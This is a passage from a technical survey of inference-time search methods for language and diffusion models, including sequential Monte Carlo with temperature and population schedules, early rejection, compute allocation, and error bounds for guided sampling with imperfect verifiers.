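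The main experiment used 240 solutions per problem, generated in groups of 40. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. "Best other verifier" is the highest percentage among three verifiers used to weight votes over independent solutions.

| Method | Llemma-7B, GSM8K | Llemma-7B, MATH500 | DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-7B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, independent solutions | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
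| Best other verifier, weighted vote | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Majority vote, twisted SMC | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Weighted vote, twisted SMC | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

Comparing the two majority votes isolates the effect of SMC on the solutions. On MATH500, SMC added 3.0 points for Llemma and 2.8 for DeepSeek. Weighting the votes added another 2.2 and 5.2 points, so some of the lead over the other verifiers may come from better scoring of the finished solutions. The table can't settle this because it doesn't show the learned value model applied to independent solutions.

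Twisted SMC also requires training a value model for each base model, and it takes longer to run than the number of solutions would indicate. Reasoning steps vary in length, so candidates that finish a step early must wait for the others before resampling. Feng and colleagues suggest resampling after a fixed number of tokens instead, which would keep the candidates synchronized but could interrupt a line of reasoning before the verifier can judge it.

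## Changing the temperature and the number of candidates over time

Beam search and sequential Monte Carlo usually use the same number of candidates and the same rule for turning scores into copies at every step. But scores are often less informative early in generation, and changes are easier to make then. Several methods therefore start with more candidates or flatter weights and narrow the search as it proceeds.

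### How the inverse temperature changes the weights

An inverse temperature of λ raises every score to the power λ before the search divides the copies. In the four-prefix example, prefixes A to D had misleading scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, and true chances of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The table shows the effect of different powers under systematic resampling. The last two columns give the probability that at least one of four completions is correct, first with the misleading scores and then with scores equal to the true chances.

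| Power λ | ESS, misleading scores | Expected copies of B | Success, misleading scores | Success, exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.765 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.775 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.740 | 0.956 |
| Very large | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.590 | 0.974 |

Among these settings, a higher power is always better when the scores are exact, but a power of 1 does best when they are misleading. Lowering the power from 1 to 0.5 loses 3.5 points with exact scores, and raising it to 2 loses 3.5 points with misleading ones. So if scores become more reliable during generation, the power should rise too.

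### Schedules that keep the target distribution

Changing λ during the search doesn't have to change what the search is aiming at. With ratio weights, the intermediate scores cancel, and they still cancel if each score carries its own power. Let λₜ be the inverse temperature at step t. The weight for that step is then

V̂(yₜ)^λₜ / V̂(yₜ₋₁)^λₜ₋₁.

The numerator at each step cancels with the denominator at the next, so the product over all steps depends only on the final reward, the final power and a starting value that all candidates share. A schedule can therefore start at λ = 0 and end at the intended value without changing the distribution of outputs, as long as there are enough candidates.

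A small change to the formula breaks this. Suppose the weights are exponential and the search multiplies each change in score by the current λ. Two candidates start at a score of 0 and finish at 0.8, but the first scores 0.9 at the midpoint and the second scores 0.3. Let λ be 5 for the first half and 10 for the second. The correct weights multiply to exp(10 × 0.8) for both candidates. The altered weights multiply to exp(5 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1) = exp(3.5) for the first and exp(5 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.5) = exp(6.5) for the second. The second candidate ends up with about 20 times the weight of the first, although both earned the same reward.

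In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested a schedule that leaves the target distribution unchanged. They use no verifier. Their target raises the base model's probability for a complete text to the fourth power, which favors texts that the model already assigns high probability. Applying the full power from the first token made the weights of 64 candidates unequal almost at once, so they raised the power from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 74.0% without the gradual rise and 76.2% with it. Raising the power over 400 tokens worked slightly worse than raising it over 100.

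Both versions have the same target distribution, so the gain of 2.2 points (11 problems) must come from the limited number of candidates or from chance. The ESS at the first check, after 64 tokens, was also higher when the rise was longer, as expected if a gentler start keeps more candidates. Some pruning still helped, since accuracy fell to 72.6% when Azizi and colleagues turned resampling off. It fell by only one point when they resampled at every check instead of waiting for the ESS to fall below half.

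A search can use the candidates' weights to set the temperature schedule as it runs, rather than fixing it in advance. *Tempered Sequential Monte Carlo for Trajectory and Policy Optimization with Differentiable Dynamics* (2026) picks each new inverse temperature so that the ESS stays near 90% of the number of candidates. For the four misleading scores above, the target ESS is 3.6, which gives a power of about 0.64. The search raises the power the rest of the way in later rounds, after random moves have separated the copies.

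This is harder with text or images that are still being generated. The tempering method can add rounds until it reaches the target, but an answer with 20 steps allows at most 20 adjustments. If the scores stay far apart, a rule that protects the ESS may not reach the full power before the answer is finished. The search must then either make one large correction at the end or accept a flatter target.

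### A rising reward weight and a shrinking population

For diffusion models, Su and colleagues change both the temperature and the number of candidates. Their "adaptive temperature" is a fixed schedule in which λ rises linearly from zero to its final value. The final value is 10 for three versions of Stable Diffusion and 6 for a fourth, SDXL, whose images are already better. Generation takes 30 steps, with resampling after steps 10, 15, 20, 25 and 29. At the first resampling, λ is a third of its final value. If the final value is 10, an image that scores 0.3 higher than another then gets exp(1), or about 2.7, times the other's weight. At the full λ of 10, it would get exp(3), or about 20, times the weight.

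The "funnel schedule" starts with 12 candidates, then keeps 10, 6, 4 and 4. It uses the same number of diffusion-model evaluations as keeping eight candidates for all 30 steps.

| Steps | Candidates | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 12 | 120 |
| 11–15 | 10 | 50 |
| 16–20 | 6 | 30 |
| 21–25 | 4 | 20 |
| 26–30 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | 240 = 8 × 30 |

Half of the budget therefore goes to the first third of the process. Resampling can shrink the population without changing the target, because each candidate's expected share of the new population still matches its share of the weight. Su and colleagues prove that the combined method converges to the target as the number of candidates at every stage goes to infinity. Their proof uses the ratio form with a separate λ for each step, although their pseudocode uses the reward alone as the weight. A limit theorem is little guide to a search that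 ends with four images and returns the highest-scoring one.

The table compares the combined method with best-of-N, using 240 evaluations for each. ImageReward guided the search, while GenEval (in percent) and HPSv2 are separate checks.

| Model | ImageReward: best-of-N, combined | GenEval: best-of-N, combined | HPSv2: best-of-N, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 1.003, 1.079 | 56.2, 57.3 | 0.2899, 0.2891 |
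| SD 2.0 | 1.174, 1.258 | 59.9, 62.4 | 0.2973, 0.2966 |
| SD 2.1 | 1.241, 1.308 | 60.0, 61.8 | 0.2977, 0.2981 |
| SDXL | 1.338, 1.430 | 64.0, 66.6 | 0.3132, 0.3112 |

ImageReward rose on all four models, which is expected because it guided the search. GenEval is a better test, and it rose by 1.1 to 2.5 points. With 553 prompts, each GenEval score has a standard error of about two points, so no single gain is convincing, but a real improvement is more likely because all four models gained. HPSv2 fell on three of the four models, so the images may match their prompts slightly better without being more appealing.

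The paper also reports some results for each change separately, which help show where the gains come from. The entries below are for SD 1.5, 2.0, 2.1 and SDXL, in that order.

| Change | Effect on ImageReward | Effect on GenEval, points |
|---|---|---|
| Rising λ, with a constant population | +0.07, +0.09, +0.07, +0.04 | +1.8, +7.1, +0.7, +0.6 |
| Shrinking population alone | +0.02, −0.01, +0.03, +0.01 | +0.2, −0.9, +0.9, −0.7 |
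| Shrinking population, added to rising λ | +0.07, +0.01, +0.02, +0.02 | +0.5, −0.9, +0.2, +2.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the rising λ. The shrinking population gave mixed results by itself. It made a clear difference when added to the rising λ only for SD 1.5's ImageReward and SDXL's GenEval score. The second row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its weights use the highest score in a candidate's history instead of the latest change. For SD 1.5 with rising λ alone, both scores are identical to those the paper lists for another variant, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

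Su and colleagues tried five population schedules on DrawBench prompts, each with a total of 240 evaluations, and chose 12, 10, 6, 4, 4 because it had the best ImageReward scores. The steeper schedule 14, 10, 6, 2, 2 did worse, as did the gentler ones and a constant population of eight. The comparison used only ImageReward and doesn't directly show which schedule shape would be best for a larger budget.

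The experiments also don't show whether λ needs to rise at all. Under the schedule, λ averages about two thirds of its final value over the five resamplings, so the schedule selects less strongly overall than the constant λ of 10 that it replaces. It would have to be compared with a constant λ of about 6.6. If that did equally well, the benefit would come from weaker selection overall and not from the timing.

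### Flattening the weights when a few candidates dominate

A schedule that depends only on the step number treats every problem alike. Entropic Annealing, which Giannone and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, responds to the weights themselves. It is a version of particle filtering for language models, and it addresses PRMs that are overconfident about early steps. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the search divides the logarithm of each score by a temperature of

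(N/ESS) · (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. This is the same as raising each score to the power of one over the temperature. The more unequal the weights, the higher the temperature and the flatter the result.

On its own, the formula would sharpen the weights near the end instead of flattening them, because 1 − t/T falls to zero and a temperature below 1 sharpens the weights. Giannone and colleagues prevent this by applying the rule only in the first half of the steps and only when the ESS is at most half of N. N/ESS is then at least 2 and 1 − t/T is at least 0.5, so the temperature is at least 1. Their pseudocode also sets 1 as the minimum temperature.

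In the earlier near-collapse example, one of four candidates has 96% of the weight. A tenth of the way through, the temperature is 3.3 and the weights become 0.55, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.14, which raises the ESS to 2.7 and cuts the leader's expected copies from 3.8 to 2.2. At the halfway point, the temperature is 1.8 and the leader's expected copies are 3.1. One step later the rule no longer applies, and the original weights would give the leader 3.8 expected copies again.

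The pseudocode also shows how the weights become so unequal. It takes the logarithm of the PRM's score and then the exponential, so each candidate's weight equals its score, and a score near zero almost eliminates the candidate.

Unlike the schedules that cancel, this one changes the target, because it makes some early scores count for less and doesn't restore their influence later. That is reasonable if those scores are overconfident, but the rule also makes weights more equal when they differ for good reason.

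On random sets of 128 problems, Entropic Annealing usually matched or slightly exceeded plain particle filtering. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-1.5B: plain, annealed | Qwen2.5-7B: plain, annealed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8, 93.8 | 96.2, 95.8 |
| MATH500 | 60.2, 66.4 | 70.3, 71.1 |
| DeepMath | 22.7, 25.0 | 34.4, 35.9 |
| OmniMath | 8.6, 10.2 | 10.2, 10.9 |

The gain on MATH500 is eight problems for the smaller model and one for the larger. In the pseudocode, the plain filter uses multinomial resampling, while the annealed one uses systematic resampling, which loses fewer candidates by chance. Some of the gain may come from this difference rather than from annealing, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

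### Whether annealing helps most with small budgets

Giannone and colleagues write that the advantage shrinks as the number of particles grows. They tested this on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles. The table shows two averages of accuracy over these budgets, one giving more weight to small budgets and the other to large ones.

| Test and base model | Favoring small budgets: plain, annealed | Favoring large budgets: plain, annealed |
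|---|---|---|
| 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.0, 5.6 | 11.2, 17.1 |
| 2024, Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1, 16.1 | 26.1, 26.2 |
| 2024, Qwen3-0.6B | 9.4, 8.8 | 14.5, 14.6 |
| 2024, Qwen3-1.7B | 20.5, 22.0 | 20.5, 28.8 |
| 2025, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9, 3.4 | 7.3, 10.8 |
| 2025, Qwen2.5-7B | 17.6, 22.0 | 21.6, 28.8 |
| 2025, Qwen3-0.6B | 12.6, 13.4 | 20.3, 22.1 |
| 2025, Qwen3-1.7B | 19.1, 18.4 | 19.1, 23.1 |

These figures show the opposite of the stated pattern. Annealing wins in four of the eight rows when small budgets count most and in all eight when large budgets count most, though two of the latter margins are below 0.2 points.

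With two particles, annealing can have almost no effect. The ESS of two weights is never below 1, which is half of N, so the rule could apply only if one particle had all the weight. Differences between the two methods at this budget must come from chance or from the resampling scheme. Annealing did better in two rows, worse in four, and tied in two.

The claimed advantage at small budgets may rest on a measure other than the accuracy of the selected answer. The headline gain of "up to 50%" comes from a chart of "task reward" for Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025, where Giannone and colleagues mark relative gains between 8% and 50%. For the same model and test with two particles, the selected answer's accuracy was 15% with annealing and 20% without.

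Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over five runs reduces the randomness of the search but doesn't add problems. In the table, Qwen3-1.7B on the 2024 test and Qwen2.5-7B on the 2025 test have the same annealed results to one decimal place. Their results at each budget are also identical (20%, 23%, 23%, 26% and 33%), although the models and problems differ. The 2026 version of the paper still contains both sets. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely. These two rows have the largest gains when large budgets count most, so the case for annealing would be noticeably weaker without one of them.

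Annealing can also use more compute than plain particle filtering with the same number of particles. On AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, it took 29% to 37% longer on average. Annealing tends to retain longer solutions, which may account for much of the extra time.

### Search compared with reasoning-trained models

Models trained to reason at length do some of this exploration within a single answer. Giannone and colleagues compared the two approaches with Qwen3-1.7B, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch off. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025.

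| Reasoning mode | Method | Token limit per answer | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Single answer | 12,000 | 16.6 |
| Off | Particle filtering | 12,000 | 26.6 |
| Off | Best-of-N | 12,000 | 28.8 |
| Off | Entropic Annealing | 12,000 | 38.9 |
| On | Single answer | 32,000 | 35.5 |
| On | Best-of-N | 32,000 | 41.1 |

With annealed search, the model without reasoning scored higher than a single answer with reasoning. It also beat two other small reasoning models, which scored 23.1% and 33.6%. However, the token limits apply to each answer, so even four particles of 12,000 tokens can use 48,000 in total, compared with 32,000 for one reasoning answer. The search also needs a 7-billion-parameter PRM. When the reasoning model was allowed several answers too, it again scored higher.

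The long token limit was essential. At 4,000 tokens, annealing scored 18.9% and plain particle filtering 20.0%. The 38.9% score is also well above the 26% that annealing reached with 32 particles, which was the best result for the same model and test in the budget comparison. So token limits or the choice of runs may affect the score as much as the annealing rule does.

### Successive halving

Successive halving, a method from bandit theory for narrowing a set of options, divides its sampling budget equally among rounds. In each round, it samples every remaining option the same number of times, then drops the worse half. With eight options and 240 samples, each of the three rounds uses 80 samples. The eight options get 10 samples each, the best four get 20 more each, and the best two get 40 more each. The options that survive longest therefore get the most accurate estimates.

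The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let there be K options with rewards between 0 and 1, a budget of n samples, and a gap of at least Δ between the best option's average reward and any other's. Suppose that each round uses only its own samples. In a round with S options left, each gets n/(S·log₂K) samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can stray, a given rival looks at least as good as the best option with probability at most

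exp(−nΔ²/(2S·log₂K)).

The best option drops out only if at least S/2 rivals look as good. The expected number of such rivals is less than S times the expression above, so the probability that there are S/2 or more is less than twice that expression. S is never larger than K, and there are log₂K rounds, so the total probability of losing the best option is at most

2·log₂K · exp(−nΔ²/(2K·log₂K)).

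With eight options and a gap of 0.5, the bound is about 1% for 1,200 samples. For 240 samples it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, though the method may still work well. More importantly, the error falls exponentially as the budget grows.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses successive halving to choose how many reasoning samples to draw per question. Each round tests the remaining settings on a new batch of questions, keeps the more accurate half, and doubles the batch size. The method's assumptions are reasonable here because each setting stays the same between rounds, so new questions provide more evidence about it.

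Prefixes are different because scoring one again repeats the same error. A search can score several different continuations instead, but if the verifier overrates the approach they share, the error stays in the average. Suppose the best prefix has a value of 0.6 and a rival has a value of 0.5, but the verifier consistently overrates the rival's continuations by 0.2. Their averages then settle at 0.6 and 0.7, and a larger budget makes the search almost certain to choose the rival.

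Extending a prefix also changes the option being scored. A bad step may make it much less valuable, so scores from earlier rounds no longer describe it. To satisfy the assumptions, the search would have to keep each prefix fixed, complete it many times and check the finished answers. If the check is exact and any correct answer will do, the search can stop at the first success, long before it has enough samples to identify the best prefix.

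The funnel schedule resembles successive halving but distributes compute differently. Successive halving uses the same amount of compute in every round, so each survivor gets more samples as the number of candidates falls. The funnel uses 120 evaluations before its first resampling and 20 in each of its last two periods, because each image needs one evaluation per step however many others remain. This suits diffusion models, where late computation can do little to change an image. In a language model, a late step can still ruin a solution, so the search could use the compute this frees to sample more continuations from each survivor.

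### Rejecting weak outputs early

A search can also reduce the number of candidates without copying any of them. Speculative rejection, a 2024 method that reduces the compute needed for best-of-N, starts many answers at once, scores them with a reward model while they are incomplete, and stops generating the lowest-scoring ones while the rest continue.

Suppose 64 answers would each take 1,000 tokens, and the search drops half of those remaining after 250, 500 and 750 tokens. It generates

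250 × (64 + 32 + 16 + 8) = 30,000 tokens

instead of 64,000, and finishes eight answers. If the answer that best-of-64 would have returned survives all three cuts, the result is the same at less than half the cost. If each cut has a 5% chance of removing it, it survives with probability 0.95³, or 86%.

The fair comparison for early rejection is best-of-30, which generates the same number of tokens. If final scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 30 about 2.0. So early rejection can gain at most 0.3 standard deviations, and it loses part of this whenever it drops the best answer. Cutting sooner increases the possible gain, but the scores are less reliable at that point.

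Early rejection doesn't copy prefixes, so the surviving answers share no text beyond the prompt. This avoids particle impoverishment, but the search can't use a promising prefix more than once. Early rejection is useful when good complete answers are fairly common and most of the compute would otherwise go to finishing bad ones. When each answer needs several unlikely steps, copying a prefix that already has some of them can save much more compute.

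### Dividing compute among verifier calls and problems

The same reasoning applies to verifier calls. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) filters intermediate steps with low-compute rules and a learned ranking, then assigns verifier calls according to how uncertain the choice is. On the MATH benchmark, this method was more accurate than best-of-N, majority voting and beam search, with 44% fewer verifier calls.

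Other methods adjust the amount of search to each problem. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Yu and colleagues) adapts the number of particles to the problem's difficulty and reaches 80.6% on MATH500. The paper also finds that a very low effective sample size (ESS) at any point strongly predicts a wrong answer, while the choice of resampling scheme matters little. A search could add candidates when ESS is very low, although a low ESS may just reflect a hard problem. For diffusion models, *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Cyclic Diffusion Search* adjusts the depth of exploration and the stopping time to each input.

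If a single problem needs only one correct answer and each prefix's chance of leading to one is known, every completion should go to the prefix with the highest chance. When the budget is shared among several problems, each needs its own correct answer, so repeated attempts at an easy one soon become wasteful. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) treats each question as a bandit arm and proves that adaptive allocation can answer more questions than an equal split.

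It seems natural to give the hardest problems the most attempts. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, shows why this can fail. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and a problem has already been assigned k attempts, one more adds

p(1 − p)^k

to the expected number of solved problems, since it helps only if the others fail. After eight attempts, this is 0.002 for p = 0.5, 0.043 for p = 0.1 and 0.005 for p = 0.005. The next attempt should go to the problem of intermediate difficulty, because the easy one is probably solved and the hardest one is likely to stay unsolved.

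This explains a weakness in Park and colleagues' rule for turning a PRM's score into a number of samples. The rule gives the maximum number to nearly impossible problems. Bae compared the rule with the best possible allocation on stored results for mathematics, code and formal proofs. It captured at least half of the available gain on benchmarks the model mostly solves, but at most 13% on hard ones, even when it used the true success rates.

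In practice the success rates are unknown, and without information to tell the problems apart, the best plan is to try the unsolved ones in turn. When Bae used a related model's past results on the same problems as a starting estimate, Thompson sampling raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain nearly disappeared when the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers, because on hard problems the accepted wrong answers can outnumber the correct ones.

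## How scoring errors accumulate and what can be guaranteed

A search that guides a long output relies on many intermediate scores, each of which can be slightly wrong. Some of these errors cancel during generation, while others add up. Recent theory gives conditions under which sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps the total error small, and an estimate of how many candidates that takes.

### Two errors that mislead a single path

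The simplest guided method follows one path, sampling each step with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the verifier's score for the resulting prefix. The method is exact when the scores are exact, but Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples in which modest scoring errors make it fail.

The first example uses the strings of a, b and c that earn a reward only if they contain no c. Suppose the verifier overrates every prefix ending in a by 20% and scores all other prefixes exactly. In the target distribution, a and b are equally common, but each letter on the guided path is an a with probability 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545. A guided path of 100 letters therefore contains 54.5 a's on average instead of 50.

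The total variation distance between the guided path's distribution and the target is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. Here the difference is largest for the event "at least 53 a's", which has probability 0.31 under the target and 0.66 under the guided path, so the distance is 0.35.

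| String length H | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 400 | 0.64 |

No score is off by more than 20%, and the errors don't grow with the string. The distance increases because every error pushes in the same direction. For an overrating of ε, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it reaches a constant. The guided path still never produces a c, so all its strings earn the full reward, but it produces some of them too often.

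In the second example, the path also loses reward. The base model generates 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the reward by e, or about 2.72. Under the target distribution, each letter is therefore 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.73. The verifier gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one letter shorter, so its scores are never off by more than a factor of 1.9. But the score for a new letter doesn't depend on that letter, so 0 and 1 remain equally likely at each step, as they would be without a verifier. Over 100 letters, the path has 50 ones on average instead of 73, and its distance from the target is above 0.98.

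The delayed scores contain nearly all the information needed, and SMC can use it. With ratio weights, a candidate that adds a 1 gets a weight of 1.46 one step later, and one that adds a 0 gets 0.54. Resampling then corrects the proportions if the search still holds both kinds of candidate.

Rohatgi and colleagues chose these errors by hand, but they also trained small neural networks to predict the reward in the a-b-c task. The single-path method again ended further from the target than their method, which can erase letters, and the gap grew with string length. Delay can also arise in training if values are much harder to learn at some positions than at others. They built a task in which many values depend on whether a count is odd or even, which is notoriously hard for neural networks to learn, while later positions reveal the answer.

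### Coverage and divergence

Two quantities determine how many candidates SMC needs. The first is the action-level coverage C_act, which measures how much likelier the target distribution makes a step than the base model does. It is the largest value, over all prefixes and steps, of

π*(step | prefix) / π_ref(step | prefix) = V*(new prefix) / V*(old prefix).

In the a-b-c task, the target assigns probability 1/2 to *a* and the base model assigns it 1/3, so C_act is 1.5. If one decisive step raises the chance of a correct solution from 5% to 50%, C_act is at least 10.

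The same ratio for complete outputs, called the sequence-level coverage, can be as large as C_act to the power H. For a-b-c strings of 100 letters, it is 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. Independent sampling would need that many strings on average to find one without a c, so a guarantee that depends only on C_act is a large improvement.

The second quantity measures the verifier's error. At each step h, exact values define an intermediate target π*_h, proportional to π_ref · V*, and the verifier's scores define an approximate one, π̂_h, proportional to π_ref · V̂. The chi-squared divergence between them is

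χ² = Σ π*_h(prefix)² / π̂_h(prefix) − 1,

where the sum runs over all prefixes of length h. It is 0 when the two distributions agree. If the scores put half of the approximate distribution on hopeless prefixes and divide the other half correctly, every good prefix has half its proper share, and χ² is 1.

Golowich and colleagues show that, when all values are positive, the divergence also equals

E[V̂/V*] · E[V*/V̂] − 1,

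with both averages taken over prefixes from the exact intermediate target. If a verifier doubles every score, the first average is 2 and the second is 1/2, so the divergence is zero. In the a-b-c example, half the relevant prefixes end in a, so the averages are 1.1 and 0.917 and χ² is only 0.008. It stays at 0.008 however long the string becomes, whereas the error of the single path keeps growing.

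### How many candidates SMC needs

Let C_χ² be the largest chi-squared divergence at any step. Golowich and colleagues prove that, with N candidates and ratio weights, the total variation distance between SMC's output and the target is at most

√(H² · C_act · (C_χ² + 1) / N).

This assumes the search uses the exact reward at the last step. Every quantity except N describes the problem and the verifier, so the bound gives a sufficient number of candidates. Suppose H = 20, C_act = 2 and C_χ² = 1.

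| Candidates N | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 |
| 6,400 | 0.5 |
| 160,000 | 0.1 |

For a search with 32 candidates, the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative because a distance can never exceed 1. The steps of the proof give half the stated bound, which lowers the number of candidates needed to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 from 160,000 to 40,000. That is still far more than anyone uses for a mathematics problem.

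The bound's growth with the horizon H is more encouraging than its absolute size. Doubling the horizon from 20 to 40 steps raises the number of candidates required by the stated bound fourfold, to 640,000. Drawing complete outputs and accepting them in proportion to their reward could need up to 2²⁰ (about a million) attempts for 20 steps and 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) for 40.

The bound describes one output from each of many independent runs, so it doesn't guarantee that the outputs of a single run differ. A search whose candidates all descend from one ancestor can still satisfy the bound if that ancestor varies correctly from run to run.

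### Why the bound holds

Let W be SMC's unbiased estimate of the average reward Z, the product of V̂(y₀) and the average weights from all rounds. If each run's output also counted in proportion to its W, the outputs would follow the target distribution exactly. In fact every run counts equally, so the error comes entirely from the variation in W between runs, and the total variation distance is at most

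E|W − Z| / (2Z).

To limit this variation, Golowich and colleagues track a quantity that, after step h, equals the estimate so far multiplied by the average of V*/V̂ over the weighted candidates. It starts at Z and ends at W, because the last scores are exact. Scoring errors make it fluctuate, but its expected change at every step is zero because the factor V*/V̂ offsets them.

Each fluctuation comes from averaging N independent draws, so its typical size falls as 1/√N. It also depends on how large a single draw can be, which is

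V*(new) / V̂(old) = [V*(new) / V*(old)] · [V*(old) / V̂(old)].

The first factor is at most C_act, and the chi-squared divergence controls the second. On average, each step therefore changes the running quantity by at most Z·√(C_act · (C_χ² + 1)/N), and H steps change it by at most H times that amount.

Adding the sizes of the changes is pessimistic, because random changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The usual alternative is to add variances, which would replace H by √H. But Golowich and colleagues give a case where the variance is very large although the divergence is small. The base model starts rare prefixes of a certain kind with total probability 2^(−H/2). The verifier doubles their score at every step until it is too high by a factor of 2^(H/2), then gradually corrects it. These prefixes never take up more than about half of the intermediate distribution, but with 40 steps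 the variance of the running estimate reaches at least a million divided by N. An analysis based on variance would therefore require the number of candidates to grow exponentially with H. Nobody yet knows the best possible dependence on H.

### Rare large errors and restarts

The chi-squared divergence is very sensitive to rare mistakes. If a verifier gives one good prefix in a thousand a score close to zero, the divergence can be arbitrarily large, even though the worst consequence is to lose that one prefix in a thousand. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for any threshold M:

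H·√(M · C_act / N) + the sum, over steps, of the chance that π*_h/π̂_h is at least M.

The chance that a prefix is badly underrated is measured over prefixes drawn from the exact intermediate target. With 20 steps and a chance of one in a thousand at each step before the last, the second term is 19 × 0.001 = 0.019. Using more candidates doesn't reduce this term, but it is small enough to accept.

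If the verifier is never wrong by more than a fixed factor C_∞, a small change makes SMC much more accurate. After each run, the search returns its output with probability proportional to W, and otherwise starts again. This makes runs count in proportion to W, which is the correction that the proof calls for. For a distance of δ, the number of candidates must then grow as

H · C_∞⁴ · C_act² · log(C_∞ · H/δ),

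and the search needs on the order of C_∞² · log(1/δ) runs. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as many candidates under the first bound. Here, with H = 20 and C_∞ = 2, it takes only 38% more per run. The weakness is the factor C_∞⁴. A verifier that is sometimes wrong by a factor of 10 raises the requirement by 10,000, and a learned verifier can be wrong by far more than that on unfamiliar prefixes.

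### SMC can fail with a perfect verifier

With an exact verifier, a single guided path samples exactly from the target distribution, but SMC does not. Golowich and colleagues prove this with another task, in which the base model generates 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step and each 1 doubles the reward. Under the target distribution, each digit is therefore 1 with probability 2/3.

With two candidates, SMC extends each by a random digit and gives each 1 a weight of 2 and each 0 a weight of 1. A quarter of the time both digits are 0, so SMC can't select a 1. Another quarter of the time both are 1, so it always does. In the remaining half, it selects the 1 with probability 2/3. Overall, the probability of selecting a 1 is 0.583 instead of 0.667. The bias shrinks with more candidates, to about 0.15/N, but never disappears, because a round with more 1s has a higher total weight and each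 1 gets a smaller share of it.

The same bias applies at every step. Over 100 steps, the distance from the target is about 0.61 with two candidates and about 0.04 with 32. The distance in this task is at least proportional to √H/N until it reaches a constant, so SMC needs on the order of √H candidates even with exact scores. The general upper bound for 100 steps and 32 candidates is about 20, roughly 500 times the actual distance.

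Golowich and colleagues remove the competition by adding rejection sampling. Their version, SMC-RS, fills each new population as follows.

1. Pick one of the current prefixes at random and let the base model extend it by one step.
2. Keep the new prefix with probability V̂(new)/(η · V̂(old)), where η is a constant at least as large as the biggest ratio of successive scores.
3. Repeat until there are N new prefixes.

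A step's chance of acceptance no longer depends on the content of the other candidates. With one candidate, SMC-RS is the same as the single guided path, so it is exact when the verifier is exact. With N > 1 candidates, the distance from the target is at most the sum of √χ² over all steps, divided by √N. This sum is zero if the verifier is exact.

The improvement is greatest when the verifier is nearly right. For the a-b-c task with 100 letters, where the verifier overrates the letter a by 20% but the rewards at the end are exact, the general bound for SMC requires about 1.5 million candidates for a distance of 0.1, while the bound for SMC-RS requires about 8,200. SMC-RS generates an average of η steps for each one it keeps, but η is only 1.8 here. If the scores can rise steeply in a single step, η is large and most of the compute goes to rejected steps.

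The result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' observation that resampling added little in twisted SMC when accurate scores were used to choose each token. Rejection sampling extends this use of scores to longer steps, such as whole lines of mathematics, which have too many possibilities to enumerate.

### Consistency between successive scores

The previous bounds compare the verifier's scores with exact values, which are rarely available. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) instead compares the scores with each other. The exact value of a prefix equals the average value of its continuations. A verifier's scores may not satisfy this rule, and the mismatch is called the Bellman error. It is at most ε if every score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the average score one step later.

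Zhu and Lu prove that a single guided path is within 2Hε of the target. This bound is below 1 only if ε is less than 1/(2H), which is 0.5% for 100 steps. The bound can be very loose. In the a-b-c example, overrating a makes successive scores inconsistent by about 10%, so the bound for 100 letters is at least 20, while the actual distance is 0.35.

Their lower bound shows when the cost must be exponential. They consider every method that samples steps from the base model and asks for scores of prefixes. If such a method has to come within 1/3 of the target for every verifier with Bellman error up to ε, its worst-case cost grows at least as fast as

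(1 + ε)^(2H/3).

With ε = 0.1, the required computation doubles about every 11 steps, and with ε = 0.01 about every 105. The proof uses a case where the best outputs can be reached only through one long sequence of choices, and the scores provide no useful information about which sequence it is. The method must then try sequences one by one.

This result is compatible with that of Golowich and colleagues, who need only a polynomial number of candidates when scores are wrong by a constant factor, because the two results describe different errors. A 10% inconsistency at each step can compound over 100 steps until the earliest scores are wrong by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. In the a-b-c example the inconsistencies don't compound, because every score stays within 20% of the exact value. The exponential bound applies to the worst verifier with a given Bellman error, and many verifiers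 with the same error are much easier to use.

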